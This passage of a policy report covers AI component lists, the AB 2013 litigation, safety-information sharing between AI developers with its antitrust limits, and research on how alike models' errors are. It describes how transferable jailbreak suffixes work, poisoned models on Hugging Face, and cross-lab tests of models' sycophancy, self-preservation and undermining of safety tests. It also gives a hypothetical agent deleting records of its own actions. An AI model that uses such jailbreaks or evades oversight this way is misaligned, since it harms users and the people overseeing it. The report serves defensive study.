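CISA's rule of one list per release suits programs that stay the same between releases, but AI products often change between them. The maker of the summarising tool can take a minute to rewrite its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each patient's record. It can load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the model. It can connect the model to an outside tool such as a drug database, and the database's owner can change its contents. If the tool uses a model on another company's servers, that company may replace the model without changing its name. Any of these changes could cause or fix the dosing error, and none requires rebuilding the program.

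A list could therefore be accurate on the day the hospital buys the software and out of date a week later. Agents make this worse. Friedman and Leiserson describe agents that a system creates for a single task. These agents act with someone else's authority, use outside services and then cease to exist. Friedman and Leiserson accept that a list can record what a system consists of but not its state at a given moment. The G7's fields cover part of the problem, since the data flow entry can include outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. But they have no field for the prompt, and the working group decided against one for how autonomously a system acts, although it thought this might become more relevant.

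Ordinary cloud software raises a milder version of the same difficulty. CISA acknowledges that its makers change it so often that a new list each time could overwhelm them and their customers. It suggests customers could fetch snapshots automatically. This could work for prompts, adapters and tool connections if the tool's maker gave each one a version number and kept a dated log. After a wrong dose, the hospital could look up which prompt the tool was using that day. However, such a log would be more a record of operation than a list of ingredients, and Friedman and Leiserson consider methods for overseeing systems in operation too immature to require of everyone.

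### Reuse, tampering and silence

Reuse is common on Hugging Face, where developers who upload a model often name the one they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this information to trace family trees among some 1.86 million models. Descendants tended to have shorter and more templated documentation than the models they came from. The hospital's problem is therefore likely to grow with each step between the original model and the product.

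Components can also be malicious. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face that carried harmful code, which could run as soon as someone loaded the file. Friedman and Leiserson cite the attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program, in which a single contributor, still anonymous, planted harmful code. A list would have helped users work out where to look afterwards, but it would not have stopped the attack, because XZ Utils was the component they believed they had.

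Large developers disclose little about what goes into their products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on how much they disclose, gave an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers changed some of the questions between editions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. The range of scores matters more than the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM sells to large firms, which may value disclosure more than chatbot users do.

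This evidence shows that companies reuse models on a large scale, often without documenting it, but not how often a flaw in a base model has passed through a chain of suppliers and harmed someone. Friedman and Leiserson write that attacks on AI supply chains are multiplying but give no count.

### Trade secrets

Many of the largest developers treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the fields for a dataset's origin and lineage will therefore often be empty for the most widely used models, where they would help most. They would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". They also suggest that a customer could ask for an assurance instead of the data. For example, a European company worried about privacy law could ask its supplier to certify that the training data met certain standards, or have an outside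 assessor confirm it, without learning where the data came from.

A lawsuit over a California law is testing the trade-secret objection. The law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026. The required topics include the sources and owners of the data, its volume, its copyright status, any personal information in it and any use of synthetic data, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. Developers do not have to publish weights or source code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued, among other things, that forced publication would destroy trade secrets and so take its property without the compensation required by the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution.

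In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, a company must identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what everyone in the field knows, and xAI had not. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. The order, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), found xAI unlikely to succeed "based on the Complaint as pled", so a more carefully drafted complaint might do better.

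Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI has to explain why its case is different. But the summaries may have been easy to publish because they reveal little. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot Grok learned from her drawings may find a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Mondaq considers xAI's position stronger for models released before California passed the law, because xAI built them without notice that it would have to describe them.

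### Compelled speech

xAI also relied on the First Amendment, which protects companies from some laws that force them to speak as well as from laws that silence them. It asked for strict scrutiny, the test that laws most often fail. PPC Land reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, for which the test is easier: a law must advance a substantial public interest and go no further than it needs to. PPC Land also thought that xAI came closer to winning on this claim than on its others.

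xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 9 November 2026 that court ruled on a California law about greenhouse gases. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) summarises the result: the state may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but the duty to report emissions from the rest of their supply chain probably violates the First Amendment.

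This distinction could matter a great deal for lists of components. A developer that describes the data it used is like a factory that reports its own smoke. A records company that has to describe how a distant supplier trained a model is more like a company that must estimate its suppliers' emissions. The comparison is imperfect, because what a product contains is also a fact about that product, and naming a component involves no estimate. A law would therefore be safer if it required each company to describe only what it made or put in, and let it link to its suppliers' lists for the rest. The hospital could get the same information by following the links, as long as every company in the chain had the same duty.

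The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed doubtful of xAI's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. Even a win for California at this stage would settle only whether the law stays in force while the case continues.

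### Attackers, names and buyers

A list could help an attacker by showing which old and vulnerable parts a hospital relies on. Listing an open-weight model adds little risk, because an attacker can download and study the model anyway. A public table of every hospital that uses the model would be much more dangerous. To address this, CISA allows access controls, so a supplier can share a list with its customers and their security tools without publishing it.

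Names cause a more mundane problem that may be harder to solve. Companies abbreviate, reuse and change model names, as the medical company did. The G7's field for identifiers accepts several public schemes as well as a company's own numbering, so two lists can identify the same model differently, and the hospital's search will miss the match. If the summarising tool runs on a model that another company hosts, the tool's maker never holds the weights and cannot compute a hash of them. A partial remedy would be to require every company that adapts a model to copy the original developer's identifier exactly.

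Buyers may also not care about the lists. A small hospital has no program to search them and nobody to act on the results, so it has no reason to pay extra for a product that includes a list. The G7 working group admits that a list does not improve security on its own and has to feed into tools that check for known flaws. Evidence from ordinary software is somewhat encouraging. Friedman and Leiserson report that more than two dozen makers of tools for software lists signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024, and that one company's tracker showed 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. Those numbers reflect activity by suppliers and regulators, but not whether buyers read the lists.

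### Voluntary, contractual and statutory lists

The G7's fields are voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following them could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act, which gives companies a reason to start. The Act requires technical documentation of software components, training data and the data's provenance, though not in the form of a bill of materials. A voluntary approach is weak because the hospital needs four companies in a row to take part, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

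Contracts can reach further, because a buyer with enough money can insist. Friedman and Leiserson offer a clause requiring a contractor to keep an inventory of all software, models, datasets, tools and services in an AI system, detailed enough to assess the effect of a newly discovered flaw promptly. The contractor need not hand the inventory over, which suits a period when nobody agrees on what fields it should contain. The clause also covers connected tools, which matter greatly for agents. But the buyer has to trust that the inventory exists. Friedman and Leiserson rely on contract law and penalties for false claims to keep contractors honest, and warn that vague requirements would give them little reason to collect good data.

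The report therefore recommends moving in stages. Its model legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the list's minimum contents with industry, researchers and civil society, and another 180 days to write them into procurement rules, so no contract would have to include a list for about two years. Friedman and Leiserson fear that companies would fight an earlier requirement because each customer would want a different list, and that talks without a deadline would never end. Both fears are reasonable, but two years is a long time when the information the list should contain may need to change.

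Statutes can bind companies that sell nothing to the government. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. AB 2013 already binds developers directly, but it requires them to disclose roughly what data went into a model, which would not help the hospital find out which model its records software uses.

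A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 8094, comes closer. U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules for large general models, including those with more than ten million monthly users or trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that built such a model on another covered model would have to link to the original's disclosure page and report its own significant changes. This would provide a simple form of lineage without requiring the second company to describe the first one's work.

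The links would probably still fail in the hospital's case. The medical company is unlikely to have ten million users, so the rules might apply to it only through a vaguer test for models that could pose a significant risk to, among other things, public health. The bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model with secret training data would qualify. If it does, nobody has to publish anything about the flawed model.

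Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that companies have asked for a single federal rule in place of separate state ones, so they may support the bill. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it on 26 March 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action at the end of August.

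### Publication and confidential filing

Unlike AB 2013, H.R. 8094 separates information for the public from information for the FTC. Companies would publish some information on their own websites and on a central FTC page in machine-readable form. They would file the rest with the FTC alone, including anything that would compromise a model's security. They could also redact details to protect security or comply with federal law, but would have to mark and justify each redaction.

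Publication serves people whom the supplier doesn't know. The developer of the flawed model has no contract with the hospital, and a researcher who wants to count the products built on one model has no contract with anyone. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of California, argues that large technology companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws can break this control. CAIDP adds a safety argument. It claims that removing certain data before training is probably the best protection against the misuse of models for biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. A high-level summary may be too general to show this, and a precise account of the removed data could help someone build such a weapon.

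Confidential filing suits that kind of detail better. It also weakens the trade-secret objection, since information that only a regulator sees can stay secret from competitors. But a regulator that holds the lineage of every medical model in confidence does not help the hospital unless it also has the staff and the legal power to send warnings. It could at least combine the lists to see how many hospitals rely on the same model, which no hospital can do. That count is the starting point for any oversight of critical suppliers.

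## Safety information shared between developers, from 2023

A hospital can use a list of components to find out that its software contains a faulty model, but only after someone has discovered the fault. A developer is often the first to discover it, and its competitors' models may have the same fault. Developers can warn one another about weaknesses, accidents, dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, directly or through an intermediary they all trust.

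Suppose a criminal discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a chatbot to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and uses it to write ransomware. The same wording works on six companies' chatbots, and he moves to the next whenever a company blocks him. If each company takes two weeks to notice, he has twelve weeks of help. If the first company to notice sends the wording to the other five and they block it within three days, he has seventeen days.

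Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that some jailbreaks work on more than one developer's models. They used open-weight models to find strings of characters that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, make a model answer it. The strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's chatbots too, but seldom on Anthropic's Claude 2. A warning about a jailbreak may therefore be useless to some recipients, though each can easily check by trying the wording on its own model.

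Sharing can also reveal patterns. If an agent deletes the record of its own actions twice a year at each of six developers, each developer may blame an ordinary bug, but someone who saw all twelve cases might find a common cause. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that public databases of AI incidents leave out near misses, because they record only harm that deployed systems have already caused.

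### From a pledge to an agreement

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One was to share information with each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose mandate included building secure channels for sharing this information. Amazon and Meta joined later.

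The six members signed a sharing agreement only in March 2025, after a year of work by their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats of theft or tampering; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all related to safety or security. A member that receives a jailbreak may train its own model to resist it or add it to a set of tests, but may not use the information to plan a rival product.

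The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a serious event, usually because a law requires it. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that California's SB 53 has required such reports from large developers since January 2026. Officials learn from these reports that something has gone wrong, but other companies whose models have the same weakness may not.

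According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had shared, or give an example of a fault that one company fixed because another had reported it. The claim may well be true, but the only evidence available to outsiders is the participants' own account.

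According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies also use the channel to detect rivals, especially Chinese ones, that copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. They have a commercial reason to do this, because the copies can undercut the originals on price, and US officials estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The Forum's director gave Congress a safety reason, which is that a copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both reasons can be genuine, but a competition authority will examine an exchange more closely if it protects its members' profits.

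Members also need to agree on which warnings are urgent. One jailbreak might produce an explanation of ransomware that anyone could find in a library, while another might produce working ransomware. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a first scheme for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four things that assessors score: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

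### Two companies test each other's models

Developers can also test each other's models for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, reported wrongdoing to outsiders or helped with misuse, and whether they could undermine safety tests. The scenarios were simulated, and the testers switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models.

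According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared to be seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI (2025) ran its tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% when they were unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong. Users would rank these models differently depending on whether they care more about getting a reliable answer or getting any answer at all.

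VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary chat models. The agreement is useful because the companies designed their tests separately. One test is not enough, however, since o4-mini resisted jailbreaks but was among the models that cooperated more readily with misuse.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the exercise was weaker because the companies tested only models that the public was already using. Tests before release could catch a fault before it harmed anyone, but they would also show a competitor how good the next model is. It is also unclear how much the exchange changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in the meantime, was much less prone to flattery, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's tests led to the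 improvement.

### How pilots and banks share warnings

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the danger, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

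America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA's analysts remove anything that would identify the pilot, warn whoever can fix the hazard and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

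NASA has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust the reporting system. It is harder to establish how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. A rise in reports of one hazard may only mean that more pilots have begun to notice it.

American banks began sharing warnings about cyberattacks in 1999, through the first of many information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that is attacked tells the centre, often anonymously, which internet addresses and files the attacker used, and the other members block them. Companies can also exchange such data with the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempted the data from freedom-of-information requests.

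Those protections did not guarantee much sharing. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the volume of threat data shared through the government's automated exchange had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a large contributor had stopped taking part. Even a large volume would be weak evidence that the exchange worked, because sharing is meant to stop attacks and few recipients can count how many they stopped.

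The Frontier Model Forum resembles the banks' centre more than NASA's system, because companies share information with each other without going through a public body. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in either of those. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if one of six developers sent a warning about a fault in a coding agent, for example, the other five might quickly work out who sent it.

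### When competitors may exchange information

Developers also worry that sharing could break competition (antitrust) law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, almost always do harm, so courts condemn them outright, or *per se*. Courts judge most others case by case under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

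The Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law, and the department can bring criminal charges. States and private companies can also sue, and a private plaintiff that wins normally receives three times its losses. So a developer that trusts the government not to object may still fear a lawsuit from a competitor.

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. An exchange can be unlawful if it helps companies stop competing, even if they never agree to stop. For example, two developers that tell each other next spring's prices can both raise them without promising to. The legal risk of a safety warning depends on what else a competitor could use it for.

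| What a developer shares | Use for safety | Use to a competitor | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a jailbreak | Others can block it | Little | Low |
| An attacker's methods | Others can watch for him | Little | Low |
| Test results for a released model | Others can check for the same fault | Some, but it could run the tests itself | Low |
| Dangerous capability of an unreleased model | Others can prepare safeguards | Shows how advanced the next model is | Moderate |
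| Planned prices or release dates | Little | Shows when it can stop competing so hard | High |

A safety motive does not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that an industry cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. Developers who share details of a jailbreak don't need this defence, because they go on competing as before. They would need it if they agreed at the same meetings on how long to delay their next models. For that reason, companies that want to coordinate a slowdown have asked for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

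Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies that exchange their future prices can break it even if they never charge those prices, and a single meeting can be enough. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 101 also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and prove it if challenged. An exchange of jailbreaks would probably not restrict competition, so it would not need the exemption. An exchange about unreleased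 models might restrict it, and the developers would then have to show that a vaguer warning would not have worked as well.

### American guidance and its gaps

The US authorities have already dealt with a similar worry. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical data about cyber threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware. Mondaq notes that the statement did not cover prices, output or business plans, and that courts may find such guidance persuasive but do not have to follow it. In 2015 Congress exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. But it gave the Act an expiry date, and let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

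Under these rules, a jailbreak that helps criminals write ransomware might count as a cyber threat, but one that helps them culture a pathogen probably would not, even if the same two employees exchanged both in the same message. Felstead supports a draft bill by the Law Reform Institute that would close this gap by exempting exchanges made to prevent, investigate or mitigate "a frontier model risk". The scope of the exemption would depend largely on how the bill defined that phrase.

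The agencies used to offer more general guidance. In 2000 they published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" in which they would not normally challenge an agreement. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research when at least three independent groups could do comparable work. These zones would have been little help to the Forum, whose members include most of the leading American developers, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would judge agreements outside the zones.

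The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, their reasons were that the case law had changed and that the guidelines' methods of analysis were out of date. They published no replacement, and Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) suggests that they ran out of time to do so.

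On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance and asked for comments on subjects including data sharing. They had issued no replacement by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but many still wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

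Developers can already get some antitrust protection without new guidance. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If its members notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times that amount. The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks it would probably protect developers who design safety tests together. It does not cover exchanges about prices or marketing that the research doesn't require. It protects only companies that are making or performing a contract, so a developer that calls a competitor about a new jailbreak would be safer if the two had already signed a contract.

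A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department replies that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it declines to say. In October 2014 the department gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, a security company that planned a platform for sharing data about cyberattacks. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents a state or a private company from suing.

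The department reviews only planned conduct, so the Forum could not get a letter about the warnings its members already exchange, but it could ask about its plan to include other developers. The process usually takes months, which is too slow for a new kind of exchange during an emergency. In 2020, however, the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days, and they could make the same promise for requests about AI safety without a new law.

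### Admissions and leaks

A developer that warns others about a flaw in its own system can also create evidence that it knew about the flaw. Suppose a developer tells its competitors in March that its chatbot can talk people into revealing their bank passwords, and in May a customer loses his savings this way. His lawyer will want the March message because it proves that the company knew. The companies that received the message have a similar problem if their own chatbots do the same and they took no action. A developer that says nothing leaves less evidence, so the law can give developers a reason to stay silent.

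The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses value when participants fear penalties or lawsuits. It also opposes rules that could require companies to report to the government because they took part in an exchange. This is reasonable, because a company will hesitate to mention a minor oddity if doing so starts an official inquiry. But the Forum's members would also benefit from narrow reporting duties. An incident serious enough to report by law should reach the regulator whether or not the company has told its competitors.

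As a compromise, a court could refuse to admit the March warning as evidence but still let the customer use the company's own test records to prove that it knew of the danger. This would leave the customer with most of his case. The protection for pilots is similar, since they can still face penalties if the FAA learns of a violation from another source and the conditions for leniency are not met.

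A stored collection of working jailbreaks would save an attacker months of effort, and every company that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Instead of sharing a jailbreak, a developer could share a filter that recognises it, but then recipients could not test whether their own models were vulnerable. Details of dangerous capabilities may also fall under export controls, which restrict what companies can tell foreigners. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on export controls, antitrust law, and when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given the government.

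### Developers outside the exchange

A criminal who uses chatbots for ransomware needs only one that still works. If six companies warn one another but not a seventh, he can move to the seventh. An exchange among the largest developers therefore protects their own customers better than it protects the criminal's victims.

Kolt and colleagues propose sending warnings only to developers that contribute information. This discourages companies from using others' information without sharing their own, but a start-up with nobody to look for jailbreaks may have nothing to contribute, and its model may need the warnings most. Under a fairer rule, small companies might only have to report what they happen to find and keep what they receive secret. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, so smaller companies would have to wait.

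Sharing safety information with foreign developers is harder. Members of the Forum accuse some Chinese companies of copying their models and are unlikely to send those companies a list of working jailbreaks. A warning would also achieve less because most Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers could fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

Excluding developers can also harm competition. AI Central argues that developers who set safety thresholds together gain influence over when a competitor's model can reach the market. It cites no case of this happening to a particular company, but the concern is reasonable. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American stockbrokers, and hope to launch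 it by early 2027. If customers came to expect its approval, a developer would have trouble meeting the body's standards without seeing the warnings behind them.

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker first and publish the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Developers could treat jailbreaks the same way, so that outsiders would eventually learn of them. But publication would also give attackers instructions for exploiting every open-weight copy still in use, and those copies would remain vulnerable however long the developer waited to publish.

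## Monitoring how alike models are, from 2025

A convergence monitor would put the same questions to many models at regular intervals and publish how often they make the same mistakes. Without one, a developer that hears of a fault in a competitor's model has to test its own model for the same fault. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may ask a second chatbot to check the answer, but this helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistakes. Since 2025 researchers have made many of the measurements a monitor would need, mostly in one-off studies, but they disagree about what the results mean.

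A useful measure of how alike two models are has to be based only on their mistakes, or subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Otherwise, accurate models would seem alike even if they had nothing else in common, since two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at mistakes. They used two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on Stanford University's, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

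Suppose two models answer the same four-option questions. They are both wrong on 20 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of those, so they agree on 60% of the questions they both miss. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree on about 33%.

The average pair scored 60% on Stanford's leaderboard, compared with 33% for random picking. On Hugging Face's, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. All pairs on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Stanford's scored above the random rate.

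On Hugging Face's leaderboard, models with the same architecture agreed on errors 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same developer 6.6 points more often. On Stanford's leaderboard, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. So the pharmacist can't count on much protection from buying her second chatbot from a different company, especially if both companies sell very accurate models.

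But random picking is a weak baseline. Asked to choose the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Lima and Oslo, nearly everyone who gets it wrong will choose Sydney. Accurate models may agree on errors more often just because they rule out Lima and Oslo. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some questions are harder than others. Their measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview someone, because two systems that are both wrong have necessarily made the same mistake.

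### Twenty employers

To study hiring, the researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They simulated employers who all advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had chosen a quarter of the applicants by lottery, 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the 20th power).

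The gap is less alarming than it looks. If twenty employers all interview the same quarter of applicants, 75% get no interview, whether the employers have perfect judgement or share one terrible model. Nobody can tell good judgement from a shared mistake by the share of people whom everyone rejects unless they also know which applicants were suitable.

Kim and colleagues had people rate 450 of the résumé and job pairs, then used the ratings in a second simulation where each employer could hire one person. The best applicants were less likely to find a job when all employers used the same model than in the other markets that used models. Employers did best when each used one of the newest models from five companies, although those models were more alike than a random selection. In this case, the newer models' accuracy was worth more to employers than variety.

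Applicants who found jobs ended up with employers they liked better when all employers used one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job in that market, and about seven times as likely in a market where employers chose at random. Monitoring only the share of people rejected everywhere would miss these effects.

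### Subtracting chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract chance agreement instead of looking only at errors. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would be possible:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

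The two models in the example were both right on 60 questions and chose the same wrong option on 12, so they agreed on 72%. Independent models that were each right 70% of the time would both be right on 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7). They would both be wrong on 9% and choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and CAPA is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

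CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives to each option. Two models that narrowly prefer different options then count as close. Many developers don't reveal these probabilities, but the measure still works if the researcher gives the chosen option a probability of 1, as in the example.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers, so that copies and closely related models would not distort the result. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

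Similarity between models already matters because developers often use one model to mark another's work. The researchers had nine models mark written answers by 39 models without an answer key. The nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Alibaba model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Alibaba model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

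A developer who knows this can choose a judge that makes different mistakes from the model it grades. A monitor could help developers make that choice without involving a regulator.

### Questions with no right answer

Requests for a slogan or a poem have no correct answer, so shared mistakes can't be used to measure how similarly models respond to them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They then scored how close the lists were, with 1 meaning that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

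Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity score between 0.71 and 0.82. Sometimes the wording matched too, as when DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is a weak comparison, because a description of a phone case and a poem about grief will differ whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues call it a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range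 Jiang and colleagues had found between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition.

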